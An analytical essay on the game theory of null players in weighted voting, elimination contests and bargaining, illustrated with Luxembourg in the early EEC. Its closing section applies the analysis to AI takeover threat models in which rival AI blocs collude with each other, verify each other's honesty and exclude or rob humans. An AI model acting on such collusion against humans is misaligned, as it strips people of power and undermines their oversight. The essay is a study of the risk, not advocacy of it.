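In the uneven fight, humans cut the stronger side's chance of winning by one percentage point when k is 2, and by about three-hundredths of a point when k is 10. In the even fight, humans matter more as k grows. Each side has a 50 per cent chance without them, and if the stronger side always wins, their support raises that to 100 per cent. A sharp threshold therefore confines a small player's influence to near-ties, while a blurred one gives it a little influence in almost every fight.

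For any finite k, adding strength to one side always raises its chance of winning, so humans with any weight are never exactly null. Their power can be exactly zero only if the threshold is sharp and the others know enough about where it lies, but it can be close to zero even when neither condition holds. In the uneven fight with k at 10, humans could help or hurt the two stronger blocs so little that those blocs would have almost as little reason to bargain with them as under a fixed quota of 51.

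## Whether states or factions that nobody needs are eliminated

The treaty guaranteed Luxembourg a seat in the EEC Council even when its vote could not affect the outcome. In a struggle without rules, the winners can take everything the losers have. Suppose weight now means resources, such as money or armies, and a coalition with more than half of the total can impose its will. Balance-of-power theorists call a state inessential if it belongs to no minimal winning coalition, which makes it a null player. Its survival depends on what the stronger states can promise each other and what they expect to do after it is gone.

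### Threats and counterthreats

In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), the political scientists Niou and Ordeshook give each state an amount of a divisible resource. Each state wants as much of the resource as possible, and its amount also measures how well it can fight. No outside authority enforces agreements. They had first studied this setting in 1986, as an exchange of threats and counterthreats.

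A threat is a proposed winning coalition together with a new division of the resources that would benefit its members. A threatened state can respond with a counterthreat by proposing another winning coalition that includes itself and giving at least one of the attackers a reason to change sides. The counterthreat is viable if the other attackers cannot undo it with a better offer. Niou and Ordeshook prove that every state can protect itself from elimination if and only if every state belongs to some minimal winning coalition.

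In their example, states A to E have 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. A can win with any one partner. The other four have 180 together, so they can win without A only if all four join. Every state is therefore essential. Suppose A, B and C threaten to divide the 80 units of D and E, which would give A 150 and B and C 75 each. D and E can respond by giving A 15 units each. A then reaches 150 without a fight, and D and E keep 25 each.

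B and C cannot win A back with a better offer, because if A had more than 150, which is half of the resources, it could take everything else. At exactly half, A is safe from the others but needs a partner to attack anyone, and a partner that helped it would be its next victim. Polborn and Polborn note that a distribution in this model is stable only if one state has exactly half.

Now suppose four states have 100, 100, 99 and 1 units. The total is again 300, and any two of the three large states can win together. If the two states with 100 threaten the smallest, it can offer them only its one unit, which brings neither of them near 150. It can propose an alliance with one of them and the state with 99, but those two already have 199 and do not need it. Any winning coalition that an inessential state joins would still win without it, so the other members can expel it and take back whatever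 they promised.

The state with 99 is in a much better position. If the other two large states threaten it, it can give one of them 50 units and keep 49. The distribution is then 150, 100, 49 and 1. This makes the smallest state essential, because the state with 150 could win with its help. By the theorem, nobody can then eliminate the smallest state. Its survival may therefore depend on whether the large states threaten each other before they threaten it.

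### Whether anyone else would resist

The shared assumption of this theory is that a state must be able to arrange its own defence. Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, compares two versions of this assumption. In the strong version, a threatened country must itself be a crucial partner in the coalition that deters the threat, so only members of minimal winning coalitions are guaranteed to lose no resources. In the weaker version, which Horowitz calls traditional, some coalition must be available to deter any threat, whether or not that coalition needs the victim. Even countries outside every minimal winning coalition then keep all their resources.

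The disagreement with Niou and Ordeshook is thus over who deters attacks. If only one of the states with 100 units attacks the smallest state, the other two large states have 199 between them and can stop it without the victim's help, provided they are willing. If both states with 100 attack together, the remaining two have only 100 between them, so the defence works only if one attacker changes sides.

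If the larger states cared only about their own safety, it is hard to see why they would defend a null player. When a null player loses its resources, the power of the others does not change. A losing coalition that took all of those resources would still lose, since it would have lost with the null player as a member, and a winning coalition would still win. This is true whether one attacker takes everything or several share it, and even if the attackers absorb every null player at once, because null players remain null when they combine. The attackers gain resources but no power, and states that stand aside are no weaker against a future coalition that needs more than half of the total.

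An agreement to resist every attack could give countries a motive to defend a state that nobody needs. Niou and Ordeshook (1991), in *Realism versus neoliberalism*, show that balance of power and collective security can both be equilibria of the same game. A balance of power does not guarantee every country's security, so countries have to watch their share of the resources. Collective security protects everyone, which lets countries pursue absolute gains, but it is a less robust equilibrium. It is not always strong, because a group of countries, such as two large states that agree to divide a small one, might gain by abandoning it together. Nor is it necessarily perfect, because countries might not find it worthwhile to carry out a promised punishment when the time comes.

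Horowitz lists other things that can make the balance of power fail, including conflict-averse states, technology that favours attackers, economic growth and obstacles to forming alliances. Several of these are especially dangerous for a state that nobody needs. Conflict-averse defenders will give up first on a state whose loss does not weaken them, and an attacker with a technological advantage may conquer it before they decide whether to help.

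Victims can also survive because their attackers distrust each other. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, models a war in which attackers gradually absorb the victim's resources. Suppose states with 110 and 100 units attack one with 90, and the victim concentrates its defence on the state with 110. The state with 100 meets no opposition and can absorb the victim's resources faster than its ally can. If it absorbs 50 units, it will have half of the 300 units in the system, so its ally has good reason to join the victim before that happens. How much the victim keeps depends on how quickly the unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how quickly its ally can redirect its own resources. Wagner suggests the dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example.

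In this model, systems of two to five states can be stable, and systems of three are the most stable in a sense that Wagner defines. Binding agreements can make a system less stable, as one would expect if attackers' distrust of each other protects their victims. But that distrust does little to protect a null player such as the state with 1 unit, because absorbing it cannot make any attacker dangerous. An attacker can pass the halfway mark by absorbing a victim only if the two would have won as allies, and no state needs a null player as an ally to win.

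### Coalitions that turn on their members

So far, the null player has mattered to nobody because the larger states looked only at the present distribution. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, ask what happens if they also consider whom they would face next. In their model, each member of a ruling group, such as a junta, has a fixed amount of power. A randomly chosen member proposes a smaller coalition that includes itself, and the members of that coalition vote. If those in favour have more than half of the whole group's power, everyone outside the coalition is removed for good, and the power of those removed disappears. The survivors can then repeat this. Members want above all to be in the final group, and then to have as large a share of its power as possible. They cannot protect themselves by handing over resources, and promises to spare an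 ally are not binding.

A group of two does not last unless its members are exactly equal, because the stronger removes the weaker. A group of three lasts if no member has more than half of its power and no two are equal. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of them would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses. The same reasoning applies to larger groups. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing coalition within it could take it over. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the survivors are the weakest self-enforcing coalition with more than half of the original power. If no such coalition is smaller than the whole group, everyone survives. The outcome is unique except when there are ties.

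Consider two groups of four, one with powers of 100, 94, 89 and 10 and the other with 100, 81, 70 and 10. In both, any two of the three strongest have a majority, and the player with 10 would be null in a vote. No single player has a majority and no pair is self-enforcing, so only the coalitions of three matter:

| Group | Coalition of three | Combined power | Strongest member against the other two | Self-enforcing? |
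|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 94, 89, 10 | 94, 89, 10 | 193 | 94 against 99 | Yes |
| | 100, 89, 10 | 199 | 100 against 99 | No |
| | 100, 94, 10 | 204 | 100 against 104 | Yes |
| | 100, 94, 89 | 283 | 100 against 183 | Yes |
| 100, 81, 70, 10 | 81, 70, 10 | 161 | 81 against 80 | No |
| | 100, 70, 10 | 180 | 100 against 80 | No |
| | 100, 81, 10 | 191 | 100 against 91 | No |
| | 100, 81, 70 | 251 | 100 against 151 | Yes |

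In the first group, the weakest self-enforcing coalition is 94, 89 and 10. These three remove the strongest player, and the player with 10, who was null, survives. The players with 94 and 89 could have removed the strongest without help, but the player with 89 would then have been alone with a stronger partner. The player with 10 protects the player with 89, because together they outweigh 94. In the new group any two players have a majority, so the former null player has as much voting power as the others. All three do better than in any other coalition that would last. The player with 94, for example, has 49 per cent of the power in this group, but would have only 33 per cent in a group with 100 and 89.

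In the second group, the player with 10 cannot do the same for the players with 81 and 70. Without the player with 100, the player with 81 would outweigh the other two combined, 81 to 80, and would remove them both. The player with 70 therefore needs to keep the player with 100 in the group, and the three strongest remove the weakest.

The player with 81 units of power could change this by giving up two. The coalition of 79, 70 and 10 would then be self-enforcing and would remove the player with 100. The player who gave up power would have 50 per cent of the power in the final group instead of 32 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that players may want to relinquish power in this way, and here it would also save the null player.

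### How small an unneeded player can be and survive

The two cases follow a general rule for four players of different strengths when the weakest is null and nobody has a majority. The weakest is eliminated only if its power is smaller than both the gap between the first and second players and the gap between the second and third. If its power exceeds the gap between the second and third, the strongest is eliminated. If it exceeds only the gap between the first and second, the third player may be eliminated instead. With powers of 100, 94, 80 and 10, the weakest player cannot help the third match the second, but it can help the second match the first, so these three eliminate the player with 80. The rule is the near-tie criterion applied to the rivals who would be left after the first round.

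A null player with more than a tenth of the total power therefore always survives in such a group. Suppose the weakest player is null and its power, h, is smaller than both gaps. Because it is null, the second and third players together have more power than the first and the weakest together. The first has over h more than the second, so the third must have more than 2h. The second then has more than 3h and the first more than 4h, so the total is more than 10h and the weakest player has less than a tenth of it.

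If every division of power is equally likely, a null player in a group of four with no majority survives in 60 per cent of cases. This figure comes from the mixture of extreme cases used earlier for four players, where the gap between the first and second players is a, the gap between the second and third is b/2, and the weakest player has d/4. The weakest player is null when c is more than 3a, and it is then eliminated if d/4 is less than both a and b/2, which has a probability of 2/5. The strongest player is eliminated in a third of cases and the third-strongest in the remaining 27 per cent.

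A very small player has worse odds. If the null player's share of the total is h, with h no more than a tenth, the others remove it with probability

((1 − 10h) / (1 − 4h))².

The small player survives in about 61 per cent of cases when it has 5 per cent of the power, but in only about 12 per cent when it has 1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any given set of larger players, whatever its size, newcomers who are weak enough never change which coalition survives, so the larger players remove them.

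Exact equality among the larger players is also bad for a small one. In a vote, two equal blocs make even the smallest third player decisive, but in this model two equal players can share power indefinitely because neither can remove the other. With powers of 33, 33, 33 and 1, any two of the equal players can remove both the third and the player with 1. If the three larger players' powers differ slightly, say 33.2, 33 and 32.8, no two can trust each other and the player with 1 survives.

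Being needed for a majority does not guarantee survival either. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, four players have powers of 10, 7, 4 and 2. The weakest player is not null, because the players with 10 and 2 together hold 12 of the 23 units. Theirs is the weakest coalition with a majority, the kind that the political scientist William Riker had predicted would form. But the player with 10 would then remove the player with 2. The only self-enforcing coalition with a majority consists of the players with 10, 7 and 4, so the player with 2 is eliminated. Niou and Ordeshook's condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for survival when players can remove their former allies and cannot buy safety.

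Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that under majority rule, adding or removing one member always makes a self-enforcing coalition unstable. The players with 100, 94 and 89 would be stable together, but adding a player with only 10 leads to the removal of the strongest. The paper's example is a Soviet leadership whose members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. All five can coexist, but if the strongest dies, the three weakest remove the player with 10. That player represents Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who became the most powerful Soviet politician when Stalin died in March 1953. His colleagues overthrew him four months later and had him executed. The numbers are invented to fit these events, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not test it.

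Raising the threshold for removing players does not necessarily protect them. Three players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 all survive under majority rule. If removal requires more than 58 per cent of the power, the players with 3 and 4 can still remove the player with 5, since together they have 7 of the 12 units, or 58.3 per cent. The player with 4 then has only 57.1 per cent of the remaining power, which is too little to remove the player with 3. Because the two are safe with each other, they no longer need the player with 5.

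In the model, a faction that loses power can never regain it. Real factions can often return with outside help or find allies among the winners' later rivals, and Acemoglu and colleagues name this omission as an important gap. They also assume that everyone knows everyone else's exact strength and that the stronger side always wins. Neither assumption is realistic when the sides are as close as 94 to 99 or 81 to 80.

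### When the stronger side may lose

Polborn and Polborn relax the second assumption for groups of three. The stronger side's chance of winning now follows the contest function described earlier, in which a higher k favours the stronger side. A ruler can attack alone or with a partner, and when two rulers fight, the third can join either side or wait. The losers are eliminated, and the survivors can fight again. Each ruler compares the expected result of a fight with their share of the spoils under peace, which equals their share of the total strength.

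Peace is rare. If k is less than 1, the weakest ruler always gains by fighting. If k is more than 1 and one ruler has over half the strength, that ruler prefers to attack the other two, who would have no power in a vote. Even when nobody has a majority, the distrust that keeps a group of three together in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is often too weak to prevent a fight.

Three equal rulers, for example, each receive a third of the spoils in peace. If k is 2 and two of them attack the third, they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, and each then has an even chance against the other. Each attacker therefore has a 40 per cent chance of taking everything, so the attack is worthwhile even though both know that they will fight each other afterwards.

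When k is high, the middle ruler can force the weakest into a war. Suppose the three rulers have 20, 35 and 45 per cent of the strength and k is 8. If the middle ruler attacks the strongest, the weakest has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being the last survivor if it joins the attack and about 0.3 per cent if it waits. It joins, although peace would have given it 20 per cent of the spoils. Its help matters in the first fight but hardly improves its own chances in the second, so the middle ruler has an 82 per cent chance of ending up with everything.

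A distribution of strength is stable only if all three rulers clearly differ in strength and k is neither too low nor too high. Polborn and Polborn find practically no stable distributions when k is above about 20. In most of the stable ones, the two weaker rulers together are barely stronger than the strongest. These stable cases are an upper limit, because no other order of moves would add any as long as every ruler gets at least one chance to start a fight.

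With k between about 1.2 and 2, the strongest ruler may attack the weakest while the second-strongest stands aside. The second-strongest waits because joining a fight would mean risking elimination twice. Polborn and Polborn compare this with the end of the Second Triumvirate in Rome. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC. Mark Antony did not intervene, and Octavian later defeated him too.

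The model covers only three rulers, and a group of three has a null player only if somebody has a majority, so it cannot reproduce the case of 100, 94, 89 and 10. But it does show what can happen to a third party when the other two no longer need it. With shares of 10, 40 and 50 per cent and k at 2.2, the three rulers remain at peace if war destroys none of the spoils. Now suppose war destroys part of the spoils, and a larger part when the sides are evenly matched. A war between the two strongest rulers would destroy about 38 per cent, so they would keep the peace if left alone together. An attack by the strongest on the weakest would destroy only about 3 per cent and would succeed with a probability of 97 per cent. It would raise the strongest ruler's expected payoff from 50 to about 52 per cent of the original spoils, and the second ruler would also gain by letting it happen.

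## How a player with no pivotal vote can still have influence

In the models of rulers who remove each other, a null player survived if a stronger player had a use for it. A null player can also be useful in a voting body, where members join blocs, carry messages, chair meetings and make proposals. Each of these activities may give some influence to a member whose own vote never changes a result. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* uses all four to argue that Luxembourg was not really a null player.

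### A bloc with an internal vote

A null player can gain power by joining a bloc whose members first vote among themselves and then all vote the same way. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* supposes that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg formed such a bloc in the Council. Any two of the three decide the bloc's position, and the bloc then casts all 5 of their votes. A Commission proposal needed 12 votes, so the three large states, with 4 votes each, could still pass one on their own, and any two of them could pass one with the bloc.

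Suppose Germany, France and Belgium favour a proposal, while Italy and the Netherlands oppose it. Without the pact, the supporters have 10 votes, and Luxembourg can only bring them to 11. With the pact, Luxembourg breaks the tie between Belgium and the Netherlands. If it votes yes, the bloc adds its 5 votes to the 8 of Germany and France, and the proposal passes.

Luxembourg is pivotal whenever exactly two large states are in favour, which can happen in three ways, and Belgium and the Netherlands disagree, which can happen in two. That makes 6 of the 32 coalitions, a Penrose-Banzhaf index of 0.1875. Each of these coalitions has three members and adds 3!2!/6!, or 1/60, to the Shapley-Shubik index, which is therefore 0.10. The pact changes the other states' power as follows:

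| State | Shapley-Shubik, no pact | Shapley-Shubik, pact | Penrose-Banzhaf, no pact | Penrose-Banzhaf, pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 0.233 | 0.233 | 10/32 | 12/32 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 0.150 | 0.100 | 6/32 | 6/32 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 6/32 |

On the Shapley-Shubik index, Luxembourg's whole gain from the pact comes from Belgium and the Netherlands, which each lose a third of their power, while the large states lose nothing. That loss gives Belgium and the Netherlands a reason to refuse the pact. Without the pact, two large states that want to outvote the third need both Belgium and the Netherlands, whereas under it Luxembourg can replace either one.

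The Penrose-Banzhaf index gives them no such reason. Belgium's vote is no longer decisive when the Netherlands and Luxembourg both agree with it, because they can then carry the bloc without it. Its vote becomes decisive in an equal number of cases in which the Netherlands disagrees but Luxembourg supports it. If states voted at random, Belgium would get its way as often as before, although it would sometimes have to vote for a proposal it opposed.

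That obligation is the weak point of the pact. In the example, the Netherlands has lost the internal vote and must help pass a proposal it dislikes. If it breaks the pact and votes no, the supporters have only 11 votes and the proposal fails. Whenever Luxembourg's yes would carry a proposal, one of its partners has both a motive to defect and enough votes to block the proposal by defecting.

The Benelux countries cooperated closely. They had a customs union, jointly proposed a wider economic community in 1955, and set up the Benelux economic union, which began in 1960. Article 233 of the EEC Treaty expressly allowed their regional union to continue. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* infers from this history that the three took a common position in the Council, but the history does not show that a country outvoted by the other two would have kept to that position. They disagreed, for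 example, in the crisis of 1965.

### Contacts between members

A member may also matter because it connects others. The position value measures this with a model in which pairs of members make contact one at a time, in random order. When a group connected directly or through others first has enough votes to win, the two members whose contact completed it split the credit equally. A member's position value is its average credit over all possible orders.

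For the 12-vote rule, with every pair of states able to talk, *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* gives Luxembourg a position value of 0.1003, compared with 0.1525 each for Belgium and the Netherlands and 0.1983 each for the large states. Suppose France talks to Germany, then France to Belgium, Belgium to Luxembourg, and Luxembourg to the Netherlands. The last link raises the connected states' total from 11 votes to 13, passing the required 12, so Luxembourg and the Netherlands each get half the credit. Luxembourg gets its half even though the other four states have 12 votes without it and the Netherlands could have talked to any of them directly.

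The position value has little to do with votes, as the example of three blocs of 33 and a player with 1 vote shows. The four players have six possible contacts, which form in random order. Half the time, the first contact is between two blocs, which can then win, and the small player gets nothing. Otherwise, the first contact is between the small player and a bloc, and any of the five remaining contacts will then connect two blocs, either directly or through the small player. Two of those five involve the small player, so the probability that one of its contacts completes the winning group is 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5. The small player gets half the credit for that contact, which gives it a position value of 1/10.

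The calculation never uses the small player's vote, so an observer with no vote would also score 1/10. In any body with a majority rule where everyone can talk to everyone and nobody is a dictator, a null player has a positive position value because it can be the link that completes some winning group. The measure gives players credit for being in the chain, whether or not the others needed them there.

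The blocs need the small player as a go-between only when they have no other links. If the three blocs could communicate only through the small player, every winning group would depend on it, and its position value would be 1/2, compared with 1/6 for each bloc. That influence would last only until two of the blocs started talking to each other directly.

### Pierre Werner as mediator

Such links were missing during France's boycott of the Council. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, used his good personal relations with the other governments to keep them talking, and he proposed the compromise. He later described his presidency as a chance for "creating an atmosphere and a climate of negotiation".

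A mediator without a pivotal vote can influence the result when everyone would prefer any of several settlements to continued conflict. The parties have to find one, and whoever drafts the text and decides when to present it can affect which one they choose. But a mediator cannot make the parties accept a settlement they like less than the conflict, and Werner's compromise left France and the other five still divided over the veto.

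Werner is also an imperfect example of a null player with influence. The governments were negotiating an agreement among all six, so the 12-vote rule did not apply and Luxembourg could have refused its consent like any other member. A single crisis does not show how much Werner contributed, since another chairman might have obtained the same text.

### The right to propose

The best-developed theory of how a null player can gain something concerns proposals. In David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model of legislative bargaining, members divide a fixed sum. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and they vote on it immediately. If it fails, a proposer is again chosen at random. Members accept an offer if it is at least as much as they expect to get from further bargaining, so the proposer picks the winning coalition that will accept the smallest total, offers its members just that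 much, and keeps the rest.

Take the three blocs of 33 and the player with 1 vote again, with 51 votes needed and each player equally likely to propose. Let v be the share a bloc expects and u the share the null player expects. Nobody ever pays the null player for its vote. When it proposes, it has to buy two blocs and keeps 1 − 2v, so

u = (1 − 2v)/4.

Since 3v + u = 1, each bloc expects 30 per cent and the null player 10 per cent. If chance picks the null player to propose, it offers 30 per cent to each of two blocs and keeps 40. The two blocs accept because they cannot make a binding promise to divide everything between themselves, and after a rejection either of them might be left out of the next proposal.

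*The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers* (Montero, 2010) applies the model to the 1958 Council. Luxembourg has one chance in six of proposing. When it proposes, it can secure the votes it needs by offering 71 per cent of the sum and keep the other 29, so its expected share is 4.8 per cent. This calculation assumes that members do not mind waiting, so the null player expects a share even without impatience, but impatience increases it. In the example with three blocs, the null player's expected share would rise from 10 per cent to about 13 if every delay destroyed a fifth of the sum.

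However, when somebody has a veto, a null player can gain from proposing only if the veto player is impatient. Montero notes in *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting* that a veto player's share approaches the whole sum as the loss from delay approaches zero. Suppose a dictator and a null player are equally likely to propose. A perfectly patient dictator rejects any offer below 100 per cent because it can wait for its own turn. If each delay destroys a fifth of the sum, the dictator accepts two-thirds, and the null player keeps a third whenever it proposes.

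The null player's share also depends on how often it can propose. In the example with three patient blocs, if it proposes with probability p and the blocs divide the remaining chances equally, it expects

p / (3 − 2p).

If the null player has a one in a hundred chance of proposing, in line with its weight, its expected share is only a third of one per cent. If it has no chance of proposing, its expected share is zero. If it were the only player allowed to propose, it could take everything, since the blocs would have nothing to gain by waiting.

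In the same model, Luxembourg's expected share rose only from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent when it gained a pivotal vote in 1973, because the enlargement also cut its chance of proposing from one in six to one in nine. In 1981 its Penrose-Banzhaf index more than doubled, but in Montero's calculation its expected share fell to 4 per cent.

These figures fit the early Council poorly. Luxembourg was a null player only in votes on Commission proposals, which the ministers had no right to make. The model gives Luxembourg the power to propose, but the Commission held that power and had no vote in the Council. Many Council decisions also did not involve dividing a fixed sum.

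### Weak players in the laboratory

Two experiments at the University of Nottingham show how much the right to propose helps a weak player. *Enlargement and the Balance of Power* (Montero, Sefton and Zhang, 2005) and a study by Drouvelis and colleagues each tested the paradox of new members with 160 students and the same sets of weights. In the enlarged game, [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], four players divided 120 points. The player with 1 vote is not null, but the only winning coalition that needs its vote is the one it forms with the two players who have 2 votes each. The students played ten rounds with changing partners and roles.

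The experiments differed in how proposals reached a vote. In Montero and colleagues' version, anyone could put a proposal on the screen or replace it at any time, and the first to get 5 votes took effect. Drouvelis and colleagues used the Baron-Ferejohn procedure, so the group had to vote on one proposal before considering another.

| Result for the player with 1 vote | Open bargaining | Random proposer |
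|---|---|---|
| Average earnings, all ten rounds | 5.6 points | 7.6 points |
| Average earnings, last four rounds | 0.9 points | 7.7 points |
| Games won by the minimal coalition that needs it, all rounds | 5% | 12% |
| The same, last four rounds | 2% | 19% |

By the end, the weak player earned more than eight times as much under the random-proposer procedure as under open bargaining. Everyone could propose in both experiments, but under open bargaining the others could ignore the weak player's proposal and agree on another. The right to propose is probably valuable mainly when the others have to respond. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as their deadlines, so the comparison is not a perfect test.

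Even with this procedure, the weak player earned about half of the 14.5 points that theory predicted. When it proposed a successful minimal coalition, it kept 34 points on average, while theory predicted 58. A null player would probably also find it hard to take full advantage of its turn to propose. It would also have fewer other ways to earn points, since nobody would include it when somebody else was proposing.

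Under open bargaining, the weak player's earnings fell from an average of 8.7 points in the first six rounds to 0.9 in the last four. Across all the games Montero and colleagues studied, 17 of 48 groups divided the points equally in the first round, but only 2 of 48 did so in the last. A sense of fairness, or uncertainty about who is needed, can therefore give a weak player a share for a while, but both helped it less as the students gained experience.

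Bargaining rules and players' preferences about their partners also affect outcomes. Guerci, Hanaki and colleagues (2014), in *A methodological note on a weighted voting experiment*, varied the open procedure and found that fixed roles, or a limit on how many proposals a player could approve at once, changed how often minimal winning coalitions formed. Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009), in *Power and preferences*, confirmed the basic results of the open-bargaining experiment with new data. They also found that even small changes in players' preferences about their partners significantly altered each player's payoff. A player that others like to work with may therefore earn more than we would expect from its votes.

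### Whether people can tell which votes matter

If the others do not realise that a player's vote can never be pivotal, they may still offer it something for its support. How long this lasts depends on how quickly they learn the connection between votes and power. In *An experimental study on learning about voting powers* (Esposito, Guerci and colleagues, 2010), groups of four bargained repeatedly under weighted voting, but because all the players were learning at once, it is hard to tell what any of them learned.

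In *Meaningful Learning in Weighted Voting Games*, Guerci, Hanaki and Watanabe (2015) replaced the other players with a computer. 360 students in Osaka and Tsukuba repeatedly chose which of two committees to join. One choice was between [6; 1, 2, 3, 4] and [6; 1, 1, 4, 4], where the student always had the 1 vote listed first. The computer picked a minimal winning coalition at random and divided 120 points equally among its members. The student belongs to one of the three such coalitions in the first committee and two of the three in the second, so the second gives the student twice as many points on average.

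Only 31 of 90 students chose the better committee in the first round, fewer than the 45 or so expected by chance. In a similar problem, only 22 of 90 did. More of them found the better choice over 40 rounds, even in a group that never saw its payoffs.

The students then faced a different pair of committees for 20 rounds, to test whether they had learned something general. Among those who had seen no payoffs, 21 of 30 chose correctly on their first try at the problem above, compared with 9 of 30 newcomers. Students who had seen payoffs did no better than newcomers. Guerci and colleagues conclude that only students without feedback transferred what they had learned. The evidence is less clear-cut, because in another problem 16 of 30 students who had seen their own payoffs chose correctly, compared with 5 of 30 newcomers.

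A possible explanation is that individual payoffs are mostly luck, and people who react to each one do not think about the votes. *A Mouse-Tracking Bandit Experiment on Meaningful Learning in Weighted Voting* (Watanabe, 2022) tested this with 160 students who had to click on hidden boxes to see votes and payoffs. This time the students could also check a running total of their earnings, and they transferred their learning in three of the four problems. Looking at totals may have helped, but looking at the latest payoff did not and may have made things worse. In one problem, students who switched committees after a payoff of zero and stayed after a gain paid more attention to the latest payoff and failed to transfer what they had learned.

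None of these committees contained a null player, so the experiments do not show how long people would keep paying for a worthless vote. They do suggest that people may not learn quickly from experience alone that a vote is worthless. Players who list the coalitions before bargaining would not make this mistake.

### Removing the vote

One might object that adding a bloc, a network of contacts or a right to make proposals changes the game, so none of these shows that the null player's voting power was wrongly measured as zero. A simple test is to remove that player's vote and leave everything else in place.

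A null player would have the same influence if it had no vote. If Luxembourg had no vote in the Council but kept its vote within the Benelux bloc, the bloc would cast 4 votes instead of 5. Two large states and the bloc would then have exactly the 12 votes needed, so the same coalitions would win and Luxembourg's index would still be 0.10 or 0.1875. In the bargaining example, the null player would still expect 10 per cent of the sum, because it would still need two blocs to pass its proposal. Its position value would also stay the same, and Werner could have chaired meetings even if Luxembourg had had no votes.

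The objection is therefore right about the vote. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* replies that its models include lasting legal features of the Community, such as the Benelux union that the Treaty recognised, and assume nothing about particular issues or personalities. This is a good reason to study the wider game, and it supports the conclusion that Luxembourg had influence. But it does not show that Luxembourg's vote in the Council ever made a difference under the 12-vote rule.

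Influence that does not come from a vote may be easy for others to take away, because doing so requires no change in the voting rules. Belgium and the Netherlands could have ended a Benelux pact by voting separately, and any AI bloc that gave humans an internal vote might also be able to withdraw it. Players who rely on a go-between can start talking directly, and parties to a dispute can choose another mediator.

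The right to propose depends on a rule, so its safety depends on who can change that rule. In the example with three blocs, removing the null player's right to propose would raise each bloc's expected share from 30 to 33 per cent. If 51 votes were enough to change the procedure, any two blocs could remove it.

Luxembourg was better protected because it could veto a change in the rules. The Treaty gave it a seat and a turn in the Council presidency, and all six members had to ratify any amendment.

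## Whether humans would be unneeded among AI blocs

Humans who share power with a few AI blocs may have no treaty like Luxembourg's to protect them. Several writers on AI risk expect the blocs, even rival ones, to make deals with each other and leave humans out. Their argument has five premises:

1. Coalitions decide what happens, and a coalition wins if its total weight passes a threshold.
2. Humans form a separate player with a small share of the weight.
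3. There are few AI blocs, and they cannot divide so evenly that humans hold the balance.
4. AI blocs can bargain with each other at least as well as they can with humans.
5. A player that nobody needs gets nothing.

Anyone who knows the weights and the quota can check whether a near-tie is possible. Voting theory also shows that nobody has a reason to offer anything for a null player's vote, which supports part of the last premise. The rest is assumption, because the theory takes the threshold and the list of players as given and doesn't cover who is good at making deals.

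### Two ways of leaving humans out

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, each far more capable than any human. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Linkpost*, he says the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

Under majority rule, arithmetic alone would not make humans null in that world. If the 20 AIs have equal weight, they can split ten against ten and leave humans to decide the vote, so humans have as much power as any one AI. If every AI voted by coin toss, humans would decide 17.6 per cent of votes. Yudkowsky's claim must therefore be that the AIs would never split evenly, because they would reach an agreement first. Counting coalitions can show whether any split would give humans a say, but not which split will occur.

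With fewer blocs, the arithmetic alone may be enough to leave humans without power. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI takeover scenario *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a handful of companies, each running a million copies of a few of its smartest AIs, would amount to about ten minds. Among ten blocs of random sizes, humans with about 1 per cent of the weight would probably keep some power. If there were only three companies and each company's AIs acted together, humans would almost always have none.

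AIs from different companies might also act together. Abram Demski, commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), points out that even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. If the AIs all take the same side for that reason, they form a single majority bloc, and humans are null players no matter how many companies there are.

The threshold is also an assumption, since there may be no single contest in which all kinds of power add up to one total. Humans could contribute almost nothing to research and still control the buildings and power stations that the AIs run on. They might then have no power in one kind of decision and a veto in another, as Luxembourg did in the Council. If the threshold were not sharp, humans would also keep a little influence, though perhaps too little for anyone to bargain over.

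### Deals that humans could not join

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that two rival AIs might come to trust each other by inspecting each other's minds to check that neither intends to cheat. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves so that other AIs could verify their honesty, or jointly build a third AI that represented them both. Humans could not make such deals, because they could not design a trustworthy mind or tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

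Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would respect human property to protect its reputation among other AIs. Nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens, and an AI could likewise rob humans while dealing honestly with other AIs. They compare a world in which humans own nearly everything to a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. We could predict that the human residents would eventually take over from the mice, but not when.

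*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion without assuming mind-reading. It describes a hypothetical tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want to colonize. The tribe offers to help one nation against the other. But the two nations understand each other far better than either understands the tribe, and they meet each other more often than they meet the tribe. The nation that received the offer uses it to bargain with its rival. The rival makes a better offer, and the two nations agree on terms at the tribe's expense.

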